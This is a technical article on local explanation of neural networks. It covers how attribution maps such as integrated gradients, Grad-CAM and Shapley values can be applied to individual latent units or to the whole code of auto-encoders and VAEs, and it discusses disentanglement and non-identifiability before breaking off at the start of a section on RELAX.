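# Local explanation of auto-encoder bottlenecks and of specialised computer vision networks

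## Auto-encoders, vision networks and the idea of a local explanation

A local explanation of a neural network identifies what in a particular input led to a particular result. For networks that take images, the explanation is usually an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered. Researchers developed most attribution methods for image classifiers, which sort pictures into named classes such as "dog" or "tiger cat". Many other networks produce different kinds of output. An auto-encoder turns an image into a short list of unlabelled numbers, then reconstructs the image from them. Detectors return boxes, segmentation networks a class for every pixel, and face recognition networks a measure of how alike two faces are. To apply attribution methods to these networks, researchers must also choose which number to explain, and the meaning of the map depends on that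 choice.

### Auto-encoders and their codes

An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. The encoder, the half before the bottleneck, turns an input into a list of numbers called a code. The bottleneck holds this code, and each number in it is a latent unit. The decoder turns the code back into an input.

Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The encoder $E$ receives 784 numbers and, in an auto-encoder with 10 latent units, returns 10. The decoder $D$ expands the 10 back into 784. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to lower the reconstruction loss, commonly the squared difference between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x} = D(E(x))$:

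$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{784} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Training an auto-encoder requires no labels. Ten numbers cannot hold 784 arbitrary pixel values, so a good encoder relies on regularities of digits, such as ink coming in continuous strokes, and drops the rest. Bottleneck sizes vary a good deal. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, used only four latent units for the same digits, while Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, describes a reduction from about 3.1 million numbers to about 12,000 as common for large colour photographs.

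If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best auto-encoder under squared error amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each latent unit is then a weighted sum of pixels, and the same weights describe it for every image. With nonlinear layers, the effect of a pixel on a latent unit depends on the rest of the image, so each input needs its own explanation.

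The reconstruction loss also does not control how the codes are arranged. In an extreme case that Lu describes, a sufficiently powerful encoder could assign each of $N$ training images its own whole number from 1 to $N$, and a matching decoder could recover every image perfectly. The single latent unit would then identify every training image, but its value would not correspond to any property a person could name.

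The variational auto-encoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds some order. Its encoder gives two numbers for each latent unit, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ (a standard deviation), so 20 numbers for 10 units. The network then draws the code at random:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. Keeping the noise in a separate term lets gradients pass through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ during training. To the reconstruction loss the VAE adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for every unit that departs from the standard normal:

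$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

The penalty is zero for a unit with mean 0 and spread 1, and about 2.3 for a unit with mean 2 and spread 0.5. Training therefore moves a unit away from the standard normal only where the better reconstruction outweighs the penalty. A unit that stays at mean 0 and spread 1 for every image carries no information about the image. Kingma and Welling found that superfluous latent units did not lead to overfitting on MNIST, which they attribute to this regularising effect. The penalty also keeps the codes close together around the origin, so a point between two codes tends to decode into a plausible image.

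"Bottleneck" has two other uses in the literature. The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory: choose a representation $T$ of an input $X$ that retains as little information about $X$ as possible while retaining as much as possible about some other variable $Y$. In symbols, it minimises $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. Nothing in it requires a narrow layer. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier whose middle layer consists of concepts that people named and labelled beforehand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and whose final decision depends on those concepts alone. Its middle units come with names, which is exactly what the units of an auto-encoder lack. Usage is loose, though. Even Lu describes the code of a plain auto-encoder as an information bottleneck, although the plain auto-encoder limits how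 many numbers pass through and has no term that measures information. (Sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce another network's activations, usually give up the narrowness too: they have many latent units, of which few are active at once.)

### Local and global explanation

Other vision networks often start much like an image encoder. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where in the image the filter responded. A classifier condenses the last feature maps into one score per class, while detectors and segmentation networks have a different final part.

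A global explanation describes such a network as a whole. One method is to synthesise an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that the resulting image depicts the model overall, not its prediction for any specific picture. Another method, SAGE, divides a model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among the input features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the global counterpart of the methods they survey.

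For the digit auto-encoder, "latent unit 3 follows the slant of the digit" would be a global claim, while "in this picture of a 7, the value of latent unit 3 came mostly from the pixels of the stem" would be a local one. Neither claim implies the other. A unit that follows slant across most of the collection may respond to a smudge in the corner of one odd image, and a local explanation can reveal this where a global description would average it out. Conversely, a few attribution maps that highlight the stem do not establish that the unit follows slant in general.

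### The basic attribution methods

An attribution map explains a single number computed from the network's output. Let $g$ be the target function that computes this number. For a classifier, it is usually the score of one class before the final conversion into probabilities. Let $x$ be an image with $d$ pixels, and let $\phi_i$ be the score that a method gives to pixel $i$.

The simplest choice is the gradient:

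$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast $g$ changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. Computing it requires a differentiable network, access to the network's internals and a single backward pass. The gradient can miss a pixel's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although only $x$ could have produced the rise.

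Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, for instance an all-black picture, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with 0 as the baseline, the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise. The method needs a baseline, 20 to 300 evaluations, and the same access as the plain gradient.

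Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output, counted from the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = g(x) - g(x')$$

Completeness holds because the total change in $g$ along the line from $x'$ to $x$ is the integral of its slope, and the chain rule splits that slope into one term per pixel. The same argument works for any smooth path between the two images. Every path gives the same total, but the pixels' shares can differ between paths, so completeness accounts for the whole change in output without determining a single correct way to divide it among the pixels.

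The baseline matters just as much. For $g = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each variable ½, whereas a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. With the usual black baseline on MNIST, every black pixel of the image equals its baseline value and so scores exactly zero, even if the empty gap on the left of a 3 is what distinguishes it from an 8.

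Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, works on the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of a feature map to obtain one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial g}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k w_k A^k \Big)$$

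The last step keeps only regions that raise the class score, since regions that lower it probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired object. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for the VGG classifier, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Its values do not add up to $g$. Grad-CAM also needs feature maps, so it could not explain the encoders that Kingma and Welling used for MNIST, whose single hidden layer was fully connected and had none.

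Relevance propagation starts from the value of $g$ at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ over the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 and 2 back to them. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores are complete, meaning they add up to $g(x)$ itself. In practice, a small constant is added to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. The method requires every weight and activation, and a suitable rule for every type of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function for all inputs can receive different maps merely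 because their layers differ. This objection is serious if the map is meant to describe the function, but less so if it is meant to trace how one network computes its answer.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. With pixels as the players, let $v(S)$ be the value of $g$ when only the pixels in the set $S$ are present and the others take baseline values. Then

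$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all pixels. This is the average change that pixel $i$ makes on arrival, over all the orders in which the pixels could arrive. No other division is complete, linear in $v$, equal for interchangeable pixels and zero for pixels that never change anything. Shapley values need nothing from the network except its outputs, but they need a great many of those. An MNIST digit has $2^{784}$ subsets of pixels, roughly $10^{236}$, and even a single order of arrival takes hundreds of runs. Practitioners therefore sample, or use patches as players instead of pixels. A further worry is that half-erased images may resemble nothing in the training data, in which case the scores partly reflect how the network handles strange inputs.

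Random masking, in the form known as RISE, shares that worry and is simpler. It covers the image with $N$ random masks $m^n$, each of which leaves a pixel visible with probability $p$, and records $g$ for every masked image:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g(m^n \odot x)\, m^n_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel's score is, in effect, the average output over the masks that left it visible. RISE treats the network as a black box, typically needs thousands of runs, and does not satisfy completeness.

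Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of several methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement follows from how the methods are defined. For $g = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems somewhat subjective.

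### Choosing the target function

All of the formulas above contain $g$, a single number that we have to choose. The choice is easy to miss with a classifier, whose outputs are already named numbers. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a network that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor could ask for a map of either risk or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment, and the three maps may look different.

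Other networks leave more to decide. The table gives some candidates.

| Network | Output | A possible target function | Question the map answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One score per class | The score for "7" | What in the image supports "7"? |
| Auto-encoder | A code of 10 numbers | The value of latent unit 3 | What sets this one number? |
| Auto-encoder | A reconstruction | The reconstruction loss | What makes this image hard to reproduce? |
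| Detector | Boxes with coordinates and class scores | The left edge of one box | What places the edge there? |
| Segmentation network | A class score for every pixel | The sum of the "road" scores over a region | What makes this region road? |
| Face recognition network | One embedding (a list of numbers) per image | The similarity of two embeddings | What makes the faces match? |

All of these are technically possible. Selvaraju and colleagues state that the score in Grad-CAM can be any differentiable activation. The difficulty is interpreting the score, especially when it comes from the code. Suppose an auto-encoder for images of three pixels has two latent units, $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, and ignores the third pixel. A second auto-encoder uses $z_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, with a decoder that undoes the mixing. The two reconstruct every image identically,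 but the gradient map of the first latent unit is (1, 0, 0) in one and about (0.71, 0.71, 0) in the other. Each map is correct for its own unit, but which unit the auto-encoder learns depends on chance during training.

Grad-CAM's treatment of signs causes a similar problem. It removes negative values on the assumption that a higher class score means more of the class, but the sign of a latent unit is arbitrary. If the encoder flips a unit's sign and the decoder flips it back, the reconstructions stay the same, yet Grad-CAM keeps the regions it previously removed.

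One solution is to explain the code as a whole, using a target function that measures how similar the code of an altered image is to the original code. Another is to explain a single unit and look for evidence that it represents something. In a VAE, the unit's sampled value changes with every draw, so Crabbé and van der Schaar explain its mean instead. Completeness holds for each of these choices, but only for the chosen quantity. For example, integrated gradients for latent unit 3 add up to the change in that unit between the baseline and the image, but do not account for changes in the other nine units.

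## Which pixels drive a single latent unit

Grad-CAM can differentiate the value of a latent unit instead of a class score, because both are single numbers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) did this for a VAE in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* and obtained a separate map for each latent unit.

### From one unit to a map

The encoder processes the image, and the network samples a code. Liu and colleagues then apply the Grad-CAM formula to the feature maps $A^k$ of the encoder's last convolutional layer, with unit $z_i$ as the target. Each feature map's weight is the average gradient of $z_i$ over that map. The unit's map $M^i$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

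Take a very small encoder with only two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients of latent unit 3 are

$$\frac{\partial z_3}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial z_3}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & -0.3 \\ -0.5 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

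The averages are 0.5 and −0.3, so the weighted sum and the final map are

$$0.5 A^1 - 0.3 A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ 0.5 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

According to this map, unit 3 depends on the left half of the image. The right half mattered almost as much, but ReLU removed it because it lowered the unit's value. If unit 3 is −2 for this image, the right half pulled it down, so the map omits the region that best accounts for the value. Because the sign of a latent unit is arbitrary, an equivalent VAE could produce the opposite map, with 0.9 and 0.3 on the right and nothing on the left. A simple remedy is to show the weighted sum before ReLU, with different colours for positive and negative values.

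Liu and colleagues also differentiate the unit's sampled value rather than its mean, so two draws for the same image can give different maps. They suggest averaging over repeated draws. Because the noise averages to zero, the averaged weights approach those of the mean, and explaining the mean directly is simpler.

Their evidence that the maps are meaningful for single units is mostly visual. In their examples, a unit's map covers similar regions across several images. Their larger experiments test something different, using maps of the summed code to find defects. Researchers have since applied the method to other networks. *SALVE* (2025) makes the same substitution for the units of a sparse autoencoder, and *Interpretable Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis in Rectal Cancer MRI* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to a VAE encoder with 80 feature maps of 8 × 8 positions, displaying only the top 25%.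 A relative cut-off like this marks some region in every scan, however weak the gradients are.

### Merging hundreds of maps

Ten maps per image are manageable, but many networks have embeddings of several hundred numbers. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, treat each number as an output of its own, compute a map for each, and merge the maps pixel by pixel. They compare three ways of merging. The table applies them to the scores that one pixel might receive in the maps of four units. (The variance here divides by three, one less than the number of units.)

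| Scores of the pixel | Mean | Mean absolute value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ | ⅔ |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | ¾ | ¾ | ¼ |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean can be zero both for a pixel that raises one unit and lowers another and for a pixel that has no effect. The mean absolute value avoids this cancellation but loses the direction of every effect. It is zero only if all the scores are zero, so its maps tend to highlight most of the image. Bertolini and colleagues introduced the variance to get sparser maps. When the scores lie between 0 and 1, the variance never exceeds the mean absolute value. However, the variance is zero for a pixel that affects every unit equally, as in the last row, so that pixel disappears from the map.

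To find the features that dominate an embedding, they recommend combining the variance and the mean absolute value, using one to merge feature maps and the other to merge units. They recommend the mean absolute value for both steps to find what the embedding misses. The mean is useful when a later network combines the units and the signs matter.

The arbitrary signs of an auto-encoder's bottleneck units are another reason to be careful. Reversing the sign of the third row's first unit changes the scores to −1, 1, 1, 0. The mean falls from ¾ to ¼ and the variance rises from ¼ to about 0.92, while the mean absolute value stays the same.

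### Giving a direction or a unit a name

A merged map no longer distinguishes between units, so it cannot tell us what any of them represents. One alternative is to start with a meaning and look for it in the code. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, do this with labelled examples. To explain "smiling", they average the codes of faces that smile, subtract the average code of faces that do not, and call the difference the concept vector $c$. The target function is the dot product of this vector with the code of the image, and its gradient gives the map:

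$$s(x) = \sum_j c_j z_j(x), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j c_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

As the second formula shows, the concept map is a weighted sum of the gradient maps of all the units, and the labelled examples determine the weights and signs. This removes much of the code's arbitrariness from the map. If an equivalent encoder flips the sign of unit 3, the third entry of $c$ flips as well, so its product with the unit's gradient map stays the same. Rotating the units also leaves the concept map unchanged, because the concept vector rotates with the codes.

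Brocki and Chung tested the method on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. Their VAE had 400 latent units, and they used 2,000 images per attribute to compute the averages. The maps for hats and eyebrows clearly highlighted the right parts of the face. For smiling, the result depended on how they computed the gradient. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, highlighted the mouth and chin, while rectified gradient, which also drops contributions below a threshold, highlighted the teeth and cheeks. The concept score was identical in both cases. These are favourable examples, because they chose attributes that seemed well separated and displayed the images with the highest scores.

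The method failed on dark features. Eyeglasses stayed dark in the maps even though the region around them lit up. To find out why, Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into some photographs and black squares into others. In both cases the concept score clearly separated images with a square from images without one, so the code did encode the black square. But the map highlighted the blue square and only parts of the black square's edges. They conclude that the gradient calculation is at fault, not the concept score.

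A concept vector also captures any other differences between the two groups of images. In CelebA, "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" occur together so often that their representations are intertwined, and a map for one may well show the other. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) reduces this problem for datasets whose factors researchers can control. It takes images that have the same value of one factor, such as size, but vary in everything else, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which their codes vary least. That direction represents the factor and may not align with any single unit.

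Attri-VAE, from Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, instead assigns a name to a unit during training. Suppose latent unit 1 is to follow the volume of the heart's left ventricle. For every pair of patients $p$ and $q$ in a training batch, with volumes $a_p$ and $a_q$, the loss includes

$$\big| \tanh\big( 10\,(z_p - z_q) \big) - \mathrm{sgn}(a_p - a_q) \big|$$

where $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the values of unit 1, and sgn is 1 for a positive and −1 for a negative difference. If patient $p$ has the larger ventricle and a value that is 0.2 higher, the loss is about 0.04. If the value is 0.2 lower, it is about 1.96. The unit therefore learns to rank patients by volume. This also gives it a preferred direction, so a Grad-CAM map of the unit has the same reading as a map of a class score: it shows what speaks for a larger volume.

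Cetin and colleagues used 100 heart scans, 67 of them from patients who had had a heart attack, and set 30 aside for testing. They scored how well a single unit predicts each attribute, with 1 as the maximum. Wall thickness scored 0.95 and left ventricular volume 0.89, against 0.10 and 0.14 for the best-matching units of a VAE trained without the attributes. The maps for shape attributes like these mostly covered the parts of the heart that changed when the researchers varied the unit and decoded the result. Maps for texture attributes had fewer strong regions, and the researchers found some of them hard to interpret or validate. The patient's gender had the highest score, 0.98, yet varying its unit did not visibly change the decoded heart. A viewer may therefore be unable to see what in the scan a unit relies on, even when the unit predicts its attribute well.

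### Disentanglement and overlapping maps

Attri-VAE needs a label for every attribute. Unsupervised disentanglement tries to make each latent unit follow one factor of variation, such as size or position, without labels. The β-VAE multiplies the VAE's Kullback–Leibler penalty by β, and the TC-VAE puts the extra weight on statistical dependence between the units. If disentanglement worked, one might expect the maps of different units to cover different parts of the image, so that a person could identify each unit from its maps.

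Crabbé and van der Schaar tested that expectation with three latent units on MNIST and six on dSprites, a collection of computer-generated silhouettes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. For each dataset they trained 120 VAEs, 20 for each combination of the two types with β at 1, 5 and 10. They computed maps of each unit's mean with Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients, and measured how strongly the maps of different units correlated. As β rose, this correlation fell slightly on MNIST (its Spearman rank correlation with β was −0.15) and rose on dSprites (+0.43).

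They also examined the VAE whose maps overlapped least on each dataset, and even those maps were hard to interpret. In the dSprites VAE, one unit's map covered the interior of a square in one image but only the edges in a similar image. An MNIST unit was sensitive to one image but not to a similar one. The pictures by Liu and colleagues suggest more consistency than these examples show, although the two groups used different attribution methods.

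The explanation Crabbé and van der Schaar offer for dSprites is that different factors can depend on the same pixels. Both the position and the size of a shape follow from where its edges are. To see this in numbers, reduce the silhouette to a white bar on a black line, with a partly lit pixel at each end. Let $l$ and $r$ be the brightness of the left and right end pixels. Brightening either one extends the bar on that side, so

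$$\text{width} = \text{constant} + l + r, \qquad \text{centre} = \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - l)$$

A perfectly disentangled encoder would have one unit for the width and one for the centre. At the two end pixels, the width unit's gradient map is (1, 1) and the centre unit's is (−½, ½). Both maps are zero everywhere else. Only the signs distinguish them, and many displays of attribution maps drop the signs, so both maps appear to highlight just the two edges.

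This explains why maps overlap, but perhaps not the whole increase in overlap as β rises. Crabbé and van der Schaar varied β but did not report a direct measure of disentanglement. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained 90 VAEs of six types for *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, and found that the β-VAE's penalty can make disentanglement worse on complex datasets when there are almost as many factors as latent units. Crabbé and van der Schaar's dataset, dSprites, is simple, but it has five factors and their VAEs had six units. Another possible cause is that stronger regularisation made the units' means more dependent on each other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found this in most of the methods they studied in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, even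 though the units' sampled values became less dependent. The maps explained the means, so some of the growing overlap may reflect units that really did become more alike.

Liu and colleagues approached the matter from the other side and trained a VAE to keep its maps apart. Their attention disentanglement loss compares the maps $M^1$ and $M^2$ of two units:

$$L_{AD} = 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{p,q} \min\big(M^1_{pq}, M^2_{pq}\big)}{\sum_{p,q} \big(M^1_{pq} + M^2_{pq}\big)}$$

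The loss is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. Adding it to FactorVAE, a VAE that penalises dependence between units, raised the best disentanglement score on dSprites from about 0.82 to about 0.90 at a similar reconstruction error. The best β-VAE reached 0.73. The score tests whether the unit that varies least reveals which factor the experimenters held fixed. It does not use the maps, so the improvement is not simply a result of training to reduce their overlap.

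The two experiments are consistent. Pressure towards disentanglement did not reliably separate the maps, while pressure to separate the maps went along with a better disentanglement score in one setting. The reason for the better score is less clear, because the loss does not measure disentanglement very well. In the bar example, removing the negative scores leaves (1, 1) for the width and (0, ½) for the centre, and the loss is 0.4 although the two units are perfectly disentangled. A unit and an exact copy with the opposite sign have maps that never overlap after ReLU, so their loss is 0 even though the second unit adds no information. The comparison also uses the best results of each method, and disentanglement scores vary a lot between training runs.

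Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs to measure how much disentanglement scores depend on the method, the regularisation strength and the random seed. They used six methods on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one, so a difference between best scores of 0.90 and 0.82 is hard to interpret without knowing the spread across seeds.

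### Why the units of a code are not unique

The influence of the seed has a theoretical counterpart. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any code with two or more statistically independent units, infinitely many ways of remixing the units make each new unit depend on all the old ones but leave the distribution of codes unchanged. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable because the data cannot determine which version is the true one.

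The simplest way to mix two units is to take their sum and difference, as in the three-pixel auto-encoder above. Let $z_1$ give the position of a shape and $z_2$ its size, with the two independent and standard normal. The mixtures $u = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are then also independent and standard normal. If the decoder undoes the mixing, it produces the same images, so the images give no reason to prefer position and size over their sum and difference. The same argument works for other distributions, because one can convert each unit to a normal distribution, rotate, and convert back.

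A correct map of a single unit may therefore show which pixels drive a quantity that nobody has a word for, such as $u$. There is also no reliable way to pick out a good training run without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error and several other unsupervised scores, and none consistently identified the disentangled VAEs.

Retraining does not settle the matter by itself either, because the units come out in a different order each time. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) match the units of one run to those of another before averaging over several runs. They also distinguish informative units from collapsed ones, whose distribution hardly differs from the standard normal for any input. A collapsed unit still yields a map, which will look as definite as the others if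 the software stretches every map to the full colour range. Checking the unit's average Kullback–Leibler penalty first avoids mistaking it for an informative unit.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and its scope is narrower than its reputation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores any structure that real images may have, which could lead some models to the right solution. Recent work tries to say what structure would be enough. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) characterises factors by how they act on the observation and not by statistical independence. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, take a similar view and require that factors change the image in perpendicular directions. If $f$ is the function that generates the image from the factors, then for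 any two of them

$$\Big( \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0$$

The bar's position and size satisfy this condition. Moving the bar to the right darkens the left end pixel and brightens the right one by the same amount, a change proportional to (−1, 1). Widening it brightens both equally, a change proportional to (1, 1). The dot product of these two vectors is zero, so the condition allows factors to act on exactly the same pixels, unlike a loss that pushes maps apart.

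Perpendicular directions alone do not determine the factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose location can be described by two straight coordinates or by a distance and an angle, and both descriptions satisfy the condition. They prove that the factors become identifiable if, in addition, either the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed, or every combination of factor values can occur. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the directions change across the code. Even then, the order, scale and sign of the units remain undetermined, and because the sign does, the problem with ReLU persists.

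An ordinary VAE already has a bias towards perpendicular directions, because its encoder adds noise to each unit separately. Suppose that reconstructing an image requires a precise position, with a noise variance of 0.01, but allows a variance of 0.25 in size. In the mixed units $u$ and $v$, the same noise would have a variance of 0.13 in each and a covariance of −0.12 between them. The encoder cannot produce that covariance, so the mixed code is a worse solution. If the two variances are equal, the bias disappears and whether the code is mixed depends on chance.

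Simon and colleagues tested this by giving a β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution that can include such covariances, leaving everything else unchanged. Over ten runs each, a disentanglement score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a dataset of simple silhouettes. This is good evidence that the way a VAE adds noise contributes to disentanglement, because the more flexible VAE should have done at least as well if only independence between units mattered. The effect can be weak, though. The standard β-VAE scored only 0.19 on dSprites, where most single units still responded to a mixture of factors.

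## Explaining the whole code at once

Single units may not represent anything specific, so an alternative is to find which pixels determine an image's whole code. The target function then measures how close the code of an altered image is to the original code, or to the codes of other images that the user selects.

### The inner product with the original code

Crabbé and van der Schaar call their version label-free importance. Let $f$ be the encoder and $x$ the image to explain. For any altered image $\tilde{x}$, the target function is the inner product of the two codes:

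$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x})$$

The values $f_j(x)$ stay fixed while the attribution method varies $\tilde{x}$, so they act as weights. For methods that are linear in the target function, such as the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the result is the sum of all the single-unit maps, each multiplied by its unit's value. A single run produces this sum, regardless of the number of units. The formula is the same as for Brocki and Chung's concept map, except that the image's own code replaces the concept vector.

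If the attribution method is complete, the scores add up to the squared length of the code, minus a constant. With $x'$ as the baseline, and $\tilde{x} = x$ at the image itself,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = g_x(x) - g_x(x') = \sum_j f_j(x)^2 - g_x(x') = \|f(x)\|^2 - g_x(x')$$

Like the concept map, the label-free map stays the same if the encoder rotates or reflects all its codes, because rotations and reflections preserve every inner product.

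But an auto-encoder can also add a constant to a unit or multiply it by ten in the encoder, then undo either change in the decoder. Multiplying a unit by ten multiplies its contribution to the inner product by 100. The penalty in a VAE discourages such changes, but a plain auto-encoder has no term that fixes the origin or the scale. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights with ReLU units, where 0 means the unit is inactive. In a VAE, 0 is a typical value, so if a unit represents slant, a digit with average slant gives it no weight, even though slant is as much a part of that digit's description as of any other's.

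A small encoder shows a more serious gap. Let

$$f(x) = (x_1 + x_3,\; x_2 - x_3)$$

and take the three-pixel image (0, 2, 1), whose code is (1, 1). The target function is $(\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_3) + (\tilde{x}_2 - \tilde{x}_3) = \tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2$. Its gradient is (1, 1, 0), and multiplying by the input gives the scores (0, 2, 0). They sum to 2, the squared length of the code, as they should. But pixel 3 scores 0, and removing it moves the code from (1, 1) to (0, 2).

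The inner product misses this because (1, 1) and (0, 2) both have an inner product of 2 with the original code. It changes only when the code moves along the direction of the original code, not at right angles to it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would not help, since the target function no longer depends on pixel 3. The scores also depend on the choice of origin. If the encoder subtracts 1 from the first unit and the decoder adds it back, the code becomes (0, 1) and the scores become (0, 2, −1), so pixel 3 now has a nonzero score.

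Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the ranking by hiding the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the code moved, including sideways. They used an auto-encoder that removes noise from MNIST digits, another for heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR, a network that learns without labels to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same photograph. Hiding the first few pixels moved the code sharply, hiding later ones added less movement, and hiding random pixels moved it much less. Integrated gradients did best on all three networks. The ranking is therefore useful on average, but we can't tell from a test-set average how often an individual map misses an important pixel.

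### Cosine similarity under random masks

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, compare the directions of the codes instead:

$$s(x, \tilde{x}) = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(\tilde{x})}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(\tilde{x})\|}$$

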